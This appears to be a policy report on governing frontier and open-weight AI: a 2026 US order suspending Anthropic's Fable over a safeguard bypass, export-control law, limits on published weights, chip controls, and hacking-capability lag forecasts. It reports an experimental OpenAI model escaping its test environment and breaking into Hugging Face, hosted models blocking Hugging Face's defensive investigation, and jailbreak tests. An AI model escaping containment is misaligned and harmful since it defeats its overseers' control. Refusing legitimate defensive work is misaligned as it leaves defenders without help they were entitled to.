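The outcome of the dispute partly supports both accounts. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. If one extra filter was enough for the government to lift its controls, the bypass was probably narrow, as Anthropic claimed. But the government got the fix it had asked for only after the shutdown.

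The joint review of the evidence happened mainly in the two weeks after the order. With an ordinary rule, much of that work would have come first. Acting before the review was an acceptable risk here because the government could restore access if the order turned out to be a mistake, though customers lost the use of the model for more than two weeks.

### The legal grounds and the objections to them

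Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown examined on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared its models might reach such users, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

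The second ground fits the order poorly because the regulation concerns users linked to specified countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including citizens of American allies.

A bigger problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department had never before treated it that way. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software was not an export if they did not receive the software's source code or underlying technology. Fable's users never received its weights either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked it. The bill had not become law by November.

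Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away some of its technology through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. With great effort, programmers can also reconstruct something like source code from finished software, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a copy of finished software as an export. It would be odd to treat an AI model's answers more strictly.

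The letter was also secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and the government never put anything about the episode in the Federal Register. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. An official had told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because none was as capable as Mythos, but the administration had published no standard that outsiders could use to check this.

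The secrecy mattered more because the administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, it had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order's legal basis plausible but its factual basis murky, and called on Congress to create a framework with clear standards. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

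A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A government planning to use such letters again can't be sure a court would uphold them, and an injunction could quickly cancel out the time they save.

### If Anthropic had published the weights

The letter worked because Fable was a closed model, so Anthropic could switch it off, add the new filter and bring it back.

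Suppose Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June and people had downloaded them only as fast as they downloaded GLM-5, at about 52,000 a day. By the time the letter arrived three days later, the weights would have been downloaded roughly 155,000 times. If one in a hundred downloads left a lasting copy, as assumed earlier, there would have been about 1,550 lasting copies. The fiftieth would have existed a little over two hours after launch, two days before Amazon called anyone.

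The letter would still have had some effect, since Anthropic could have taken down its own download page, closed its hosted version and kept its next model private. But Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they are public, so the copies already downloaded would have been out of Anthropic's reach. The legal position would also have been awkward, because although Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls on AI, those controls generally exclude material that is already public.

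Even if the government had sent its letter within an hour of Amazon's call, it would have been two days too late to stop an open release. A letter on 8 June could have stopped one, because Anthropic is an American company and would have had to obey. The government knew about the launch by then and had already helped to test the safeguards, but it did not yet have the finding that later persuaded it to act.

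None of the instruments below shortens detection. They save time only after somebody has noticed the danger.

| Instrument | Example | Elapsed time | Component it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | AI Act | From proposal: 39 months to entry into force, 51 to duties for general-purpose models, 63 to enforcement powers | None |
| US notice-and-comment rule | GAO's sixteen case studies | About 4 years on average | None |
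| US interim final rule | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | In effect on announcement; 4 months to the main compliance date; never enforced | Rule-making |
| US interim final rule | Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | 18 months from the promise of a replacement to release; effective on publication | Rule-making, but not the long decision before it |
| US non-enforcement announcement | AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Ended enforcement in a day; formal removal took another 18 months | Rule-making, when a government wants to drop a rule |
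| Is-informed letter | Nvidia's H20 chips, April 2025 | Binding on receipt | Rule-making and compliance |
| Is-informed letter | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About a day from Amazon's call to shutdown | Decision, rule-making and compliance |

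## What can a rule still reach after release and across borders?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can still make the model harder to find, stop companies from hosting or using it, and restrict the developer's next release, but it can't get every copy deleted. If the developer is in another country, the government may not be able to restrict even the next release. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

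### Why the US weight control left out open models

The Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has since removed, restricted exports of closed weights but exempted open ones. The export control category for weights, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, BIS did not think any model yet met the conditions but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

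The control exempted weights that counted as "published" under export law, which generally means that anyone can get them and pass them on. The Mondaq lawyers note that the exemption could depend on a model's licence, so weights with restrictive terms might not have qualified. The exemption exists because an export licence requirement can't keep weights from someone abroad who can download them for free.

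BIS applied similar reasoning to some closed models. It exempted a closed model made by further training a published one, provided the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher. A foreign buyer with enough chips could do that much training without the American company's help. BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. It used the number of training operations as "a reasonable proxy" for performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

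Suppose an American company needs a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A developer in another country then publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26, and the American company no longer needs the licence, without any decision by BIS. One foreign release could have removed the control from every closed model trained with less compute.

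Counting operations would sometimes have given odd results. If the foreign developer had trained its model inefficiently, the American model might have lost its protection despite performing much better. An open model trained with only 9 × 10^25 operations would have had no effect on the control, however capable it was.

The exemption also meant the control could not prevent open releases. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to even one customer in China, and BIS would normally have refused it. But if the company had posted the same weights on a public website, the control would have stopped applying to them.

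### Limiting the use of a published model

In the invented hospital example, the second developer published its weights in month 9, but the rule only became binding in month 16. The government would still have several ways to limit the model's use.

A rule could order hosting sites to delete a released model's files. Bengio and colleagues think this would hinder casual users but not determined ones.

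Derivatives make deletion harder even on sites that cooperate. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but compressing or retraining the model changes the fingerprint. Removing a popular model would therefore require tracing versions under hundreds of names.

The government could also ban companies from offering the model on their servers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host Chinese weights for customers. They have American offices and a lot to lose, so they would probably obey. A ban would mainly affect people who can't run the model themselves.

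For the largest models, that is nearly everyone. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even with each weight compressed to four bits, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs eighteen H100 chips to hold it. At the price Solaiman and colleagues used, the chips alone would cost $450,000.

A hosting ban would not stop a group that rents bare chips and loads the model itself, unless cloud companies had to check what their customers run. It would also become less effective against smaller models as home hardware improves. More than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 can run models of roughly 120 billion weights without a cloud service, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*.

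Another option is a procurement ban, which stops government agencies from buying or using the model and can extend to their contractors. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to hijack and to jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards). Several also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Those are good reasons to protect government systems with a ban, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from using the model at home.

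Governments can also put duties on deployers, the organisations that build a model into a product or service. A bank might have to test a model before using it or tell customers where it came from. Disclosure would be useful because a model's origin isn't always obvious. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes. People discovered this by looking at its configuration files. These duties work on organisations that expect inspections, but someone running a model in secret can ignore them.

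Finally, the government can set conditions on the developer's next version, such as outside testing before release. Of these measures, only this one can keep stronger weights from spreading. In the hospital example, it would not affect the model from month 9, but it could stop the same developer from publishing a better one in month 20. To enforce the conditions, the government needs some leverage over the developer.

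### What a recall means for a file

The European Union's formal powers go further. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that refuses a formal request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

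Withdrawal and recall are terms from product safety law. The Act defines them for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not separately for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means trying to disable it, take it out of service or get it back from the organisations using it.

The developer of a closed model can comply with an order to withdraw, recall or disable it because the developer can switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can obey a withdrawal order by deleting its own download page and asking hosting sites to delete theirs. To carry out a recall, it would have to find everyone with a copy, and it usually doesn't know who they are. It also can't disable those copies.

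Someone can make ten copies of a model file before returning or deleting it, so a recall doesn't necessarily reduce the number in circulation, as it would with toasters. A recall might persuade companies to stop using the model, especially if they worry about liability, but the Commission could never establish that it had worked.

The Act also has a gap for modified models. Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it usually have none of the Act's duties for model developers, though other laws may still apply to them.

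The Act covers foreign developers that put a model on the European market. A fine is a serious threat to a company that sells services in Europe, but a developer with no office, customers or assets there may have little reason to pay it.

### When the developer is abroad

This limit matters because the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese developers since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, and Qwen was the basis for about 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face. An American rule requiring tests before publication would bind Meta or OpenAI but might have no effect on Alibaba or DeepSeek.

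The Diffusion Rule claimed authority over weights produced anywhere in the world if their training had used certain American-designed chips or other controlled equipment. Gibson Dunn expected this to include nearly every advanced closed model, but doubted that BIS could enforce the rule abroad, or that foreign developers would even hear about it and submit to American licensing. The exemption for published weights still applied, so the rule did not cover the Chinese open models.

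Foreign developers may still have sales that a government can threaten, at least within its own territory. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving away the weights and selling the products around them. The threat of losing sales gives a government some influence over a company like Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, but much less over a laboratory that makes its money in China or doesn't need to make any.

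Thorbecke reports in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing could restrict releases itself and has proposed export controls on Chinese models. But China would make that decision for its own reasons, so other governments can't rely on it.

### What Washington had done by late 2026

American officials considered many restrictions on Chinese models in 2026. By late November they had not announced a general ban on Chinese open weights, and the main new rule was about chips.

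One proposal was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. A panel from several government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Adding DeepSeek to the US export blacklist would have limited what American companies could supply to it, but wouldn't by itself have prohibited anyone in the United States from downloading the models it had already published. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that listed companies generally need a licence to buy goods and technology under US export control, and that BIS normally refuses to grant one. Cautious companies might still have stopped using DeepSeek's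 models.

The release of Kimi K3 in July made the argument more urgent. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes one camp that wanted to designate Chinese models a national security risk and restrict their use by American companies. The other camp thought this would only benefit the expensive closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists other proposals, including a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial transactions, a ban on use in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

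The administration's public complaint was mainly about theft. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials objected to large-scale, covert distillation of American models but were willing to tolerate some other distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others accused Chinese developers of stealing intellectual property. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether the developers of the recent Chinese models had used his company's systems in this way.

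A ban based on theft would not cover the same models as a ban based on danger. A Chinese developer could train a very dangerous model without copying anyone, and a model distilled from Claude might be harmless. Officials enforcing a ban based on theft would also have to prove the copying, which could take longer than testing what the model can do.

The White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. In August, it finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models but did not plan to publish it. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. If so, it does not cover even American open-weight models, and a voluntary framework would not have bound Chinese developers anyway.

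In late November, Commerce added the Singapore unit of Alibaba, the Chinese developer of Qwen, to the Entity List, along with Megaspeed, a company under investigation for chip smuggling, and five other companies in Southeast Asia. Commerce cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, which Alibaba denied having done, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The stated reason did not concern Qwen's weights, which remained available to download.

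### Controlling chips instead of weights

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because training a leading model takes many of them, and they can't be copied and sent around the world like files.

The November rule on remote access follows this approach. Chinese companies could avoid limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries. The rule now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. It can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns if the centre later starts serving such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

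The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company training a model on that scale abroad would almost certainly need far more chips than the limit allows.

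But a developer could still do a lot below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its leading model at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100. With 760 of these chips, the training would take about five months. Developers can also use chips inside China or divide their work among unconnected data centres.

Enforcement can fail at this stage too. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the late-November listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia chips. Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made products, and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagreed because a separate rule already covers these chips wherever they are made.

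Another possible chokepoint is access to the closed models that foreign developers may be distilling. American companies run these models on their own servers, so they can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts involved. This could slow a developer that depends on distillation, though one with many false accounts may be hard to catch.

Critics of export controls accept some of this argument. According to an article in Just Security, controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays, but controls are unlikely to succeed when people around the world are releasing and adapting open models. Even so, a delay may be useful to a government worried about the next dangerous release, because chip controls could give it more warning time without the cooperation of any foreign developer.

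Export controls on American open models would be a different policy with much greater drawbacks. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access, as another Just Security article points out. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Could a government ban foreign open weights?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the government wants the ban to achieve.

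If the aim is to stop American businesses from depending on Chinese models, a ban could work fairly well. Large companies keep records and employ lawyers, so many would stop using a banned model without waiting for an inspection. The government would not have to find every copy, because a few secret users would not make the economy dependent on Chinese models.

A ban would mostly fail to stop criminals from using a dangerous model. They can download the weights from a foreign site or use copies they already have, and running a model on a private computer leaves little for investigators to notice. A ban might increase the penalty for someone caught after an attack, but attacks such as hacking a hospital are already serious crimes.

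Even a ban on business use would need difficult definitions. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, to one that an American start-up has improved, and to a derivative hosted in Europe. If Rakuten AI 3.0 counts as Chinese because it is based on DeepSeek, the ban covers a model that Japan's government helped to pay for. If it doesn't, other companies could get around the ban by retraining a Chinese model and renaming it.

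American law might also obstruct a ban. The emergency powers that officials considered do not let the president block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal courts blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. It is unclear whether courts would treat weights as informational materials, or as speech under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case weights qualify. A lawsuit could delay a ban for months while people continued to download the model.

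A ban could cost users a considerable amount. In a letter of 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. They argued that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept using the same models. The survey covered only founders in Y Combinator's own network, so it doesn't show how common this use is across American business. The Decoder notes that most of the big technology companies supporting open weights have a commercial interest in them.

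Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models and competes with free ones. It nevertheless said it had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

A ban could also hurt defenders. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to early accounts cited by the Atlantic Council. Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with hosted AI models, but they blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems instead. Under a strict ban, it would have had to break the law, find another suitable model or do without one. This is a single case, but it fits Commey's concern that restrictions can take a capability away from defenders while sophisticated attackers still get it.

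Some proposals fall between a ban and doing nothing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls for building up evidence about Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute would instead give users more American alternatives. It would let American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. This could reduce dependence on China, but people could still download the Chinese models, and the American releases would be just as hard to take back.

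Banning particular Chinese models would burden users less than banning all of them, because users could switch to another Chinese model. But officials would have to test each model first. CAISI's assessments have come out weeks after a model's release, and a ban based on one would come even later. The ban could keep the model out of new commercial products, but anyone who wanted a private copy would have had weeks to download one.

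## How much warning comes before the next open release?

In tests by the British and US governments in spring and summer 2026, the strongest open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the strongest closed ones. A government that finds a dangerous capability in a new closed model can therefore usually expect some months of warning before people can download an equivalent. But a forecast for a particular capability can easily be wrong by half a year or more. Some developers also announce a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot gave 11 days' notice for Kimi K3, and Z.ai gave about three weeks for GLM-5.3.

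### How the forecast works

Forecasters start from the date when a closed model first showed the capability and add the open-closed lag:

expected open release = date of the first closed model + lag

If a closed model first writes working attacks on web browsers in March and open-weight models lag six months behind, the forecast for an open-weight model that can do the same is September.

A lag measured by matching a new open-weight model to an earlier closed one tends to be a little too short for forecasting, because it leaves out the wait for the next open release. Suppose a leading open-weight model comes out every three months and always matches the closed models of four months before. A capability that reached closed models just too late to be matched has to wait for the next release, so capabilities take four to seven months to reach open-weight models, and 5.5 on average. Open-weight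 models that beat all their predecessors are fairly rare. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb, counts 23 among 324.

Published lags run from one release to another, so they can also understate the warning available to a government that tests closed models before launch. Anthropic, for example, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026, but it had already been testing an earlier version.

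### The lag in hacking skills

AISI based its estimate, published in July 2026, on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a skill such as finding a software flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, and each model got five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as two closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The expert-level result, however, comes from only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

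AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

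From these results, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months.

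CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with partly different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of a little over four months. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow.

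Lyptus Research measured AI models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, based on how long a human would need. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, an open-weight model can complete tasks about half as long as those the best closed model of the same date can complete.

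All these lags are shorter than the nine months of warning in the invented hospital example. The Commerce Department took twice that long to replace the Diffusion Rule. A government that starts drafting an ordinary rule when a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking skill will almost certainly finish too late.

### Why benchmarks give different answers

Estimates of general capability vary more, even for the same model. CAISI's overall figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats each AI model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, so that

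chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro would therefore have about a 25 per cent chance of solving a task that Opus 4.6 would solve half the time, and about a 7 per cent chance of solving one that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time.

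V4 Pro was closest in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months.

DeepSeek's choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so a developer could not easily train a model for them. On one of the non-public tests, which requires rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On a public test of graduate-level science, they scored 90 and 91 per cent. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics problems. When most leading models score above 90 per cent on a test, a large difference in ability may look small.

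Six measurements of the same two models give very different lags. The month counts for CAISI's GLM-5.2 results are calculated from the release dates of the closed models CAISI named.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months | not measured |
| Artificial Analysis index, matched by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
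| CAISI, hacking | no separate estimate | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| AISI, network ranges | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

The Artificial Analysis index combines results from many public benchmarks, and open-weight models look closest to the frontier on well-known public tests. They look furthest behind on private tests and long attacks. A government worried about an attack on a hospital's network should give more weight to results from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, even though there are few of them. But those ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results don't establish when an open-weight model could attack a well-defended hospital.

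The measured lag also depends on how models are matched. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5 and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. K2.6's score also has a confidence interval of about 148 to 159. An average over several models is more reliable than any one match.

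*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that average at four months for models released since January 2026. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The general lag grew slightly while AISI's lag for hacking shrank, so a government could make a mistake by using one to forecast the other.

There is much less evidence on biology. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI warns against applying its figures to anything except hacking.

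### A forecast for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful example because officials had good reason to worry about an open-weight equivalent. The simplest forecast adds one of the measured lags to 7 April 2026, but the resulting date may be too early because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If developers of open-weight models keep following the old trend at their usual lag, they will take about seven months longer than that lag to match Mythos Preview.

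| Lag used | Simple forecast | Forecast with a seven-month jump added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AISI, narrow tasks) | early August 2026 | early March 2027 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | late September 2026 | late April 2027 |
| 7 months (AISI, ranges) | early November 2026 | early June 2027 |
| 10 months (top of AISI's 2025 range) | early February 2027 | early September 2027 |

With lags of four to seven months and the full confidence interval for the jump, the adjusted forecast runs from November 2026 to December 2027. Some estimates extend beyond this range. In the blog post *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip considered one to two years realistic, which means April 2027 to April 2028.

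Kimi K3 provides an early check, since its weights came out on 27 July, shortly before the earliest date in the table. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview in CAISI's earlier tests. The two figures may not be perfectly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in the earlier tests and 24 in the later ones, but that difference is small compared with the 25-point gap between K3 and Mythos Preview. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best closed models reached 28.5.

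K3 was clearly not an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, so it provided no evidence that the four-month lag was too long. But K3 did complete the whole range in one of its ten attempts. A model can succeed at a task occasionally well before it does so reliably, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need reliability.

GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch had warned in June that CyberGym was probably close to its ceiling and had unclear instructions, so a narrow lead there is weak evidence of greater ability. Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two closed models scored higher than GLM-5.3. If independent tests confirmed that it matched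 Mythos Preview, the lag would be just under five months and the adjusted forecast would be much too late.

The forecast also depends on which skill officials mean. Epoch separates writing an exploit for a known flaw, where Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance, from finding unknown flaws, where the advance was less certain. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If that's right, part of the skill was already available to anyone, and a forecast that starts in April would overstate officials' warning time by months.

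When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it forecast that another company would take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Mythos Preview reached its first outside users. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview at writing exploits (41 per cent to 57) but slightly above it on hacking puzzles (71 per cent to 66). Whether Anthropic's forecast was badly wrong therefore depends on the test. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so its release did not mean that an open-weight equivalent was close.

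### What else can break the forecast

A steady lag can be misleading when capabilities jump suddenly, as they did with Mythos Preview. In February 2026, AISI internally estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. It also warned that its lag estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat these jumps.

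Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could shorten the lag because developers who copy a closed model this way don't have to work out everything for themselves. But they need access to its answers. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, so outsiders had little to copy, and the lag for this model may be longer than the lag measured on widely available ones.

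Researchers don't agree on how much distillation helps. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that it helps open-weight models keep up on benchmarks somewhat, but not necessarily by much. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason K3 is weak at exploits. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for exploits, because a developer copying their answers would collect few examples. This is a guess, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

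Testers can also underestimate a model through weak elicitation, meaning that they don't give it enough time, tools or guidance to do its best. Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That increased the length of hacking task it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's doubling rate, this gain equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than the whole lag.

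A larger budget would probably help the closed models in the comparison too, so the measured lag may not change much. But officials could decide an open-weight model is safe after testing it with a small budget, and a criminal could then run it with a large one. Cheap models make this more likely. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its setup for them.

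Developers also choose which skills to train. A developer that filtered hacking material out of its training data could release a strong general model without the dangerous skill, and the forecast date would pass without incident. Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so a forecast based on general capability could easily have given too late a date for those skills.

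The lag depends on business decisions as well as technical ability. Meta made its name in open-weight AI with Llama, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, compared with 149.9 for GLM-5.1, a leading open-weight model released a day earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model would have been roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was then only two months old. Alibaba likewise kept Qwen3-Max closed. A company can reverse such a decision at any time and release the weights with almost no warning.

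For these reasons, Interconnects disputed that the lag is constant. It expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general capability, partly because the largest models are so expensive to train and run. It guessed that a model on the scale of Mythos might need around 100 H100 chips, costing about $10,000 a day. That cost would limit who could run such a model, but size is becoming less of an obstacle for developers. Interconnects wrote in April that the largest open-weight models had about one trillion weights, and by July there was K3, with 2.8 trillion.

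### From the announcement to the weights

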